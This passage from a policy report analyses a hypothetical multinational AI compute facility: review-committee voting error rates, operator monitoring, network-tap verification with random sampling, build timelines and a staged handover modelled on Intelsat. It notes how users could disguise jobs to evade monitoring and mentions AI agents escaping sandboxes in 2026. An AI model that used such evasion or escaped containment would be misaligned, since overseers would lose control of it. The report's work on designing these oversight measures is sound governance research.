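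10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or 0.86 per cent. The three terms cover exactly three, four and five mistakes. There are ten ways to choose which three members are wrong and five ways to choose which four.

If approval has to be unanimous, a forbidden job passes only when all five members are wrong, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But a permitted job then needs five correct votes, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the committee would block 41 per cent of permitted jobs.

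The last two columns below assume that the committee receives 100 requests a year, of which it should refuse ten.

| Votes needed | Forbidden jobs that pass | Permitted jobs blocked | Permitted jobs blocked per year | Average time between forbidden jobs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 1 | 12 years |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 7 | 220 years |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 37 | 10,000 years |

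Requiring four votes to approve the most dangerous tests looks attractive because a company can appeal if its job is wrongly blocked, but the harm from a job that should never have run may be irreversible. If a company could take a forbidden job to a new committee of five each time it lost, however, there would be an 8 per cent chance that a majority approved it at least once in ten attempts. So the appeal panel should see the original reasons for refusal, and the company should get only one appeal unless it changes the job.

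These numbers depend heavily on the members making independent mistakes, which is unlikely because all five read the same application. Suppose that 5 per cent of forbidden requests are misleading enough to fool everyone, and that members make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. A majority would then approve about 5.1 per cent of forbidden jobs, six times as many as before, and requiring unanimity would still let through 5.0 per cent. With ten forbidden requests a year, one would pass about every two years under any of the three rules.

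Giving the members different evidence reduces shared mistakes. One could examine the code, another could interview the company's engineers, and a third could look at what the company did with earlier approvals. The council could also submit fake applications to measure how often the committee is wrong. The 10 per cent in this example is an assumption, and the real rate might be much worse for an unfamiliar kind of model.

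### Votes for advantage

A member might also vote against a competitor's job to help a company at home. Suppose member A's reviewer always rejects requests from member B's company, while the other four reviewers are honest and make independent mistakes. Under unanimity, B's company could never run a reviewed job. A four-vote rule would block 34 per cent of its permitted jobs, and majority voting would block 5.2 per cent. If two reviewers always rejected the company's requests, the four-vote rule would block all its jobs and majority voting would block 27 per cent of its permitted ones.

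Majority voting is therefore the safer choice if the states don't trust one another's reviewers, even though it lets more forbidden jobs through when everyone is honest. But if one member always approves jobs from a company from their own country, a forbidden job from that company passes 5.2 per cent of the time instead of 0.86 per cent. Replacing that member with a substitute for that company's jobs brings the rate back down to 0.86 per cent.

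Reviewers should serve as individuals, without instructions from the state that nominated them, and should give written reasons that cite a published rule. The council could also track how often each reviewer rejects requests from each state. A reviewer who refused 60 per cent of state B's jobs but 10 per cent of everyone else's would have to explain the difference.

### What the operator can see

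After the committee approves a job, the operator has to monitor it, preferably without reading the company's confidential information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can probably work out a job's type and how much compute it uses. They already have most of the information they need, such as billing records and basic data on customers' hardware use.

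The amount is the easier of the two. The operator multiplies the number of accelerators by the running time and the speed of each chip. A B200 might perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so 500 of them could perform about 9 × 10²³ in three weeks. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text). B's company could use its allocation to train a model with eight billion weights on nearly 20 trillion tokens. That model would be small by 2026 standards but still useful, and the committee had approved only a test.

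The operator would have to tell training apart from running a finished model by the pattern of activity. In a typical training run, the chips exchange corrections to the weights at regular intervals, which produces a steady rhythm in the network traffic and power use. When people use a finished model, the activity follows their requests and is less regular. This is becoming harder to judge, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. During the attempts, the machines run the model much as they would in a test.

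A user could also disguise a job, for example by adding meaningless traffic. Heim and colleagues, writing about ordinary cloud providers, list resistance to evasion among the problems that still need work. They also say that without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what data the customer trains on or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation. So the operator might see that B's company was running a model rather than training one, but not whether the model was attacking the agreed practice machines or a replica of a real power company's network.

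Unlike a commercial cloud, the facility could make inspection of the test code a condition of approval. Confidential computing could reduce the need for inspection by letting a company prove which program it ran. But a job can be unsafe even when the company has declared it honestly. In 2026, AI agents escaped from environments their developers had thought secure, so the duty officer also has to watch for behaviour the company did not expect.

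### Checking the declared job

The members would need stronger evidence if they suspected the operator as well as the user. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a system for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. According to the draft, totals such as the compute used in training are unlikely to expose a state determined to cheat. As in the fingerprinting proposal, a prover has to satisfy a verifier. If A's agency ran the facility, it would be the prover, and B, C and D would be verifiers.

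The system works in five steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic between the machines.
2. The taps calculate a hash of each piece of traffic, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the original.
3. The verifier receives the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic itself.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to put the matching traffic into a sealed computing environment with no outside connection.
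5. Machines there check the traffic against the hashes and examine the job, perhaps by running part of it again. They release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the job used an approved model.

Each side would supply some of the equipment that does the checking, and the results would have to match.

Random checks work well against large violations but poorly against small ones. If the verifier examines 1 per cent of the records, a hidden job that leaves 100 records has a 63 per cent chance of discovery, and one that leaves 500 has more than a 99 per cent chance. A secret training run would leave very many records. But a user who misused an approved model once and left a single record would go undetected 99 times out of 100.

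A state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, so even imperfect checks may deter it. According to the draft, the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty must exceed the expected gain. The council would therefore have to agree on serious penalties in advance, including for the host.

It would also have to decide how to handle false alarms. Suppose the facility produces a million records a day, the verifier checks 10,000 of them, and a technical fault spoils one check in 10,000. There would be about one mismatch a day even if nobody cheated. If the members dismissed these mismatches as faults, they could miss real cheating, but if they treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The draft calls for trials to learn what normal faults look like and for a procedure that reveals more about a suspicious job in stages until the cause is clear.

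The monitoring equipment is meant to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the hypothetical facility's chips and network, that means less than €47 million, and ideally under €5 million. These figures are targets, since the design has not yet been tested in a laboratory. The design also depends on guards and inspectors to stop people tampering with the taps, so the members would still need to trust how the machine room is guarded and inspected.

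In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put specialised checking devices in data centres and create a jointly verified data centre to analyse sensitive evidence without revealing it. The shared facility could serve as that data centre, a role that no company's cluster could easily fill.

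They are more optimistic about agreements to pool resources. They think states can verify these agreements now, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the resources. This seems right for the hypothetical facility's money and machine time. It is less convincing for tests of secret models, where members would be given very little information by design.

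Keeping the traffic for later checks would create a risk, because the stored records could contain a company's weights, its test methods and everything its model did. If A's authorities demanded the records, only a treaty organisation would have immunity. Whoever runs the cluster, the company should hold the decryption key for its records, and the operator should delete them after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless a dispute is still open.

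## Speed of setup, mixed models and staged transfers

Members of a consortium would need time to appoint a council, recruit reviewers and install monitoring equipment, and the chips they had planned to buy would age while they negotiated. A national agency may be faster to set up because it already exists in law, but members would still have to build the facility and then trust it enough to put something valuable on it. Either step could be slow.

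### How long earlier projects took

| Project | First proposal | Legal existence | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | August 1957 (first accelerator) |
| ITER, a fusion reactor in France | November 1985 | October 2007 | Planned for 2034 |
| European weather centre (ECMWF) | 1967 | November 1975 | August 1979 (first operational forecasts) |
| EuroHPC | March 2017 | Autumn 2018 | April 2021 (Vega, in Slovenia) |
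| ARIA | November 2019 | January 2023 | 2024 (first research programmes) |
| Isambard-AI | September 2023 | Not needed, as the University of Bristol already existed | May 2024 (first part), July 2025 (whole machine) |

The three treaty organisations took between five and 22 years to become legal entities, partly because of ratification. ECMWF's founders signed their convention in October 1973, and it took two years for enough of them to ratify it. EuroHPC was much faster because the EU's treaties already allowed the EU to create such bodies. ARIA took more than three years, about twice as long as EuroHPC. A new national agency is therefore not especially quick to set up, and existing agencies have the advantage.

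The ITER reactor was originally due to start in 2016, but several problems delayed it. Although Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea at their 1985 summit, the United States left the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. France and Japan competed for the site until 2005. The members mostly contribute components instead of cash, which complicated construction because parts from different continents have to fit together. Engineers also found faults in sections of the reactor vessel and cracks in cooling pipes, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly.

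A compute cluster is much easier to build than a fusion reactor, because the manufacturer delivers finished racks of a design it has already sold to other customers. The four states in the invented example should still learn from ITER to pay in cash and to choose the site before negotiating everything else.

The projects also differ greatly in size. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips and cost about £225 million, while ITER will cost more than €20 billion. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany with about 24,000 of the same chips as Isambard-AI, is a fairer comparison. EuroHPC chose the site in June 2022 and the machine opened in September 2025, a little over three years later, while Isambard-AI took less than two years. National projects can also stall. The British government announced a large supercomputer for Edinburgh in October 2023, shelved it after the 2024 election and revived it in June 2025.

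### Construction and trust

Once the members have a site and money, the local power grid probably affects the schedule more than the choice of operator does. *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large AI data centre takes 22 months from project approval to its first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning, and a 100-megawatt site needs roughly another year to reach full capacity.

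Individual projects vary much more than these averages. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months, while the company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a smaller data centre there. The hypothetical facility needs only about 15 megawatts, so it might fit into a hall that already has enough power. This is an advantage for an agency with a supercomputing centre, though the agency could also rent the hall to a treaty organisation.

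An existing legal body does not guarantee fast construction. ECMWF was more than forty years old when it chose Bologna for its new data centre in June 2017, but it did not begin producing forecasts there until October 2022. In 2024 the EU took only six months to change EuroHPC's rules so it could set up "AI Factories", supercomputing centres with services for AI developers. Progress on the EU's larger gigafactories has been slower. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, nobody had started building. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, call late infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU and suggest hiring people from industry who have built AI clusters.

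It is harder to plan how quickly a cluster will gain trust. EuroHPC's early experience suggests that users don't start using a machine as soon as it opens. Bas and Acelas report that EuroHPC received 120 AI-related applications between 2021 and September 2023, but only 30 were for its two larger types of access, and eight of those 30 projects were running. Distrust was probably not the main reason for the low numbers, because many of EuroHPC's machines were better suited to traditional science.

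A company with an unreleased model would be more cautious, and might easily wait a year or two after the facility opened for it to prove its security on older models. A's agency could open sooner than a treaty organisation, but it might need longer to gain the trust of B, C and D, who would have weaker legal protection under it. Its head start on joint tests of sensitive models could therefore be small.

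### What a delay costs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied the ten leading AI supercomputers at each point between 2019 and early 2025 and found that performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, a machine designed to match today's leaders but opened two years late would have about one-sixth (1/2.5²) of the performance of the then-leading machines. If it opened five years late, it would have about one-hundredth (1/2.5⁵).

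More chips and better chips each contributed a factor of about 1.6 a year to the growth, while the cost of the hardware rose 1.9-fold a year. The members therefore incur this loss only if they fix the design now.

| What the members fix today | Yearly growth they miss | Share of the leaders' performance after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact machine | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1/98 |
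| The budget, with chips chosen at the time of purchase | 1.9-fold | 1/4 | 1/25 |
| The number of chips, whatever they cost | 1.6-fold | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Nothing, so spending grows with the leaders' | None | Equal | Equal |

The treaty should therefore specify what the facility must be able to do and leave the choice of chips until the order is placed. It should also let the council raise the budget, because on these trends 10,000 of the newest chips and their network would cost about 40 per cent more after two years, or roughly €650 million instead of €465 million.

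The largest data centers may now be growing faster. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, finds that the largest site's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. At that rate, a fixed design's capacity relative to the largest site would fall to one-eleventh of its starting level in two years. The estimate rests on only ten record-holders, and Cottier's range after allowing for data errors was 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. He also expected no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from the same research group, estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the older figure still seems reasonable for planning.

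The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European laboratory shows how much timing matters. Reddel and Pataki thought its 200,000 superchips could compete with the leading companies by 2026. Their computing power is equivalent to about one million NVIDIA H100 chips, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare data centres. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, so the plan would have been about the right size if built on time. If it opened in January 2028 instead, it would have about a quarter of the 3.7 million projected for Meta's Hyperion site.

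The hypothetical facility would start far behind, with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Falling further behind would hardly affect research on open-weight models or trials with dummy workloads. It would affect testing more, because new models may need more memory and newer chips have better protection against administrators.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, about 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. The loss arises mainly because the owner has to wait for income of nearly $200 million a month. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, at $441 million. A company that trains its own models also loses ground to its competitors. The chips usually arrive at the end of construction, which limits how much capital sits idle.

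The invented facility would not sell most of its computing time, so it would lose much less income. Arguing about who may use the chips after installing them would be expensive, because the chips and network would lose almost €10 million in value every month over their four-year life. A delay before the order would cost little more than the salaries of a small team. The members should settle the access rules first and order the chips as late as construction allows.

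### A joint owner with a national operator

EuroHPC combines the two kinds of operator. The joint body owns its largest supercomputers and shares ownership of smaller ones with the national centres that host them. Each host provides the building and staff under an agreement that sets out the service it must deliver. The EU pays up to half the purchase price of the largest machines and receives computing time in proportion to its contribution.

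Finland and ten other countries formed a consortium for LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland. They pay the costs that EuroHPC doesn't cover and share the computing time left after EuroHPC's allocation. The Finnish national centre CSC runs the machine, so the partners didn't have to recruit a new operating staff, but they still have rights that the Finnish government can't change alone.

EuroHPC also chooses its hosts by competition, and the four states would benefit from doing the same. They could let each country's agency apply, on the condition that the host accepts outside inspection and seconded staff. If only A's agency could bid, it would have much less reason to accept those terms.

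Joint ownership would still leave the administrator accounts with A's staff. The members could instead have A's agency supply the building, power and cooling while a joint body employs the administrators. ECMWF has a similar arrangement in Bologna, where Italy provided the building and the centre runs the computers. This split takes longer to set up than handing everything to an agency, because the joint body has to recruit its own technical staff, but it does not have to wait for a new building.

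### Starting before the treaty

CERN's founders began work before their convention was in force. In February 1952, eleven states signed a short agreement that created a provisional council. The council first met that May and had chosen Geneva as the site by October. The states agreed on the full convention in July 1953, and builders broke ground in May 1954, four months before it came into force.

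The provisional council also avoided fixing the design too early. It first planned to build a larger version of an American accelerator. In August 1952 its engineers visited the Brookhaven laboratory near New York, where physicists had just worked out a much better way to focus the beam. The council switched to the new method within months. The accelerator opened in 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world. If the states had written the first design into a treaty, they might have had to renegotiate the treaty before switching.

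A provisional council for the AI facility could appoint a director, write the access rules and prepare the chip order while parliaments considered the treaty. It could also rent a few hundred accelerators and let the states test the rules on open-weight models. This would give the members a year or more of shared experience before the facility opened.

But the provisional council would lack the immunities that make a treaty organisation attractive, and any member could still refuse to ratify. B, C and D should therefore not let anyone install their chips in A until A has ratified both the treaty and the host agreement. Otherwise A could get the machine and then reopen the negotiations.

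### How an American company handed over Intelsat

Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, is probably the best precedent for starting with a national operator and replacing it later. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a worldwide communications system with other countries. Shareholders owned COMSAT, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. At that point the government had barely considered the international arrangements.

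Two years later, in August 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. The members owned the satellites together, and COMSAT managed them. COMSAT also represented the United States on the governing committee, where it cast the largest vote.

The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the committee had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously.

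The system worked quickly. COMSAT ordered the first satellite before anyone had signed the agreements, and the satellite launched in April 1965. By 1969 Intelsat could reach every inhabited continent, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the states agreed so fast. The United States was in a hurry, partly because it wanted a success in the space race. It negotiated with a small group of allies and kept the United Nations out. It also offered the allies interim terms, with a promise to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal in the later negotiations.

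The promise was kept, but slowly. The interim agreements set a target of January 1970 for permanent arrangements, but they stayed in force until the members agreed on a replacement. The United States therefore had little reason to hurry, and it tried to prolong the interim terms. Negotiations began in 1969, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that led to a final text in 1971. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gave management to Intelsat itself. COMSAT, the interim manager, continued under contract during a transition that lasted until 1979, which extended its role to about fifteen years.

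Forethought, a research organisation, thinks Intelsat could be a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. It argues that CERN is a less obvious comparison because AGI would mainly have commercial uses. Intelsat shows that states can jointly develop a technology with commercial and strategic value, and a leading country may prefer this to acting alone. The United States could have built a satellite system by itself, but it wanted to win over developing countries and needed other states to accept ground stations.

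The paper notes several differences between Intelsat and an AGI project. AGI would have much more important military uses, which would make the United States less willing to share it. Private companies own nearly all the advanced chips, whereas governments had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets. On the other hand, the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands to make advanced chips, so its allies have more bargaining power than they had in 1964. Forethought does not claim that an international AGI project is a good idea. Its later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and favours a project with a monopoly on developing AGI.

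Intelsat is weaker evidence for a neutral facility, because the Soviet Union stayed outside and set up its own system in 1971, and the interim voting rules were designed to protect American control. The shrinking American lead also helped the handover succeed. If A's companies kept getting stronger at AI while its agency ran the cluster, A would have more to lose by giving up control. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance grew.

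### What would make a promised transfer credible

If B, C and D let A's agency open the facility on condition that a treaty organisation takes over later, they need some reason to expect a future government of A to honour that condition.

A binding date helps a staged transfer happen on time. In 1977 the United States and Panama signed treaties that would give Panama the canal on 31 December 1999. A joint commission ran the canal in the meantime, and a Panamanian replaced the American administrator in 1990. Although American troops invaded Panama in December 1989, the United States handed over the canal on the agreed day. A non-binding target is much weaker. In 1998 the US Commerce Department said it meant to give up its oversight of the internet's address system by September 2000, but it did not do so until October 2016.

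The agreement should also say what happens if the date passes without a transfer. Under Intelsat's interim terms, nothing changed if the date passed. For the AI facility, the agency's mandate could expire, and it would then have to stop accepting new workloads and let the other members remove their chips. But a strict deadline could close the facility because one parliament was slow, so the treaty should take effect once A and any two other states have ratified it, and B, C and D could have the right to grant one short extension.

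Joint ownership from the start would give B, C and D something to take away if A's agency refused to leave, though the threat weakens as the chips lose value. Money in escrow, which a third party holds until both sides meet an agreed condition, would make up for that. The members could buy 5,000 accelerators at first and put the money for the other 5,000, about €230 million including the network, in escrow for only the treaty organisation to spend. If A's agency then refused to leave, A would lose half the planned machine, including about €140 million from B, C and D.

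Waiting two years to buy the second half would also get the members roughly 70 per cent more computing power for the escrowed money, because on Pilz and colleagues' figures the performance that a given sum buys grows by about 30 per cent a year.

| Stage | Operator | Machines | Work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | A's agency, under a provisional council | A few hundred rented accelerators | Open-weight models and dummy workloads |
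| Second year until a fixed date, at the latest the end of year four | A's agency, under contract | 5,000 accelerators that the members own | The same, plus older company models |
| After the transfer | Treaty organisation | 5,000 more, paid for from escrow | The same, plus unreleased models |

The treaty organisation would need trained people on the day it took over. It could appoint its senior administrators a year early to work beside the agency's staff, then offer jobs to any of those staff who wanted to stay. At the transfer, it should replace every password and encryption key and inspect the machines for hidden access.

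The limits on work are the most important part of this plan, because transferring the cluster would not recover a model that someone had copied while the agency was in charge. Satellites, by contrast, could change managers without much harm to the members.
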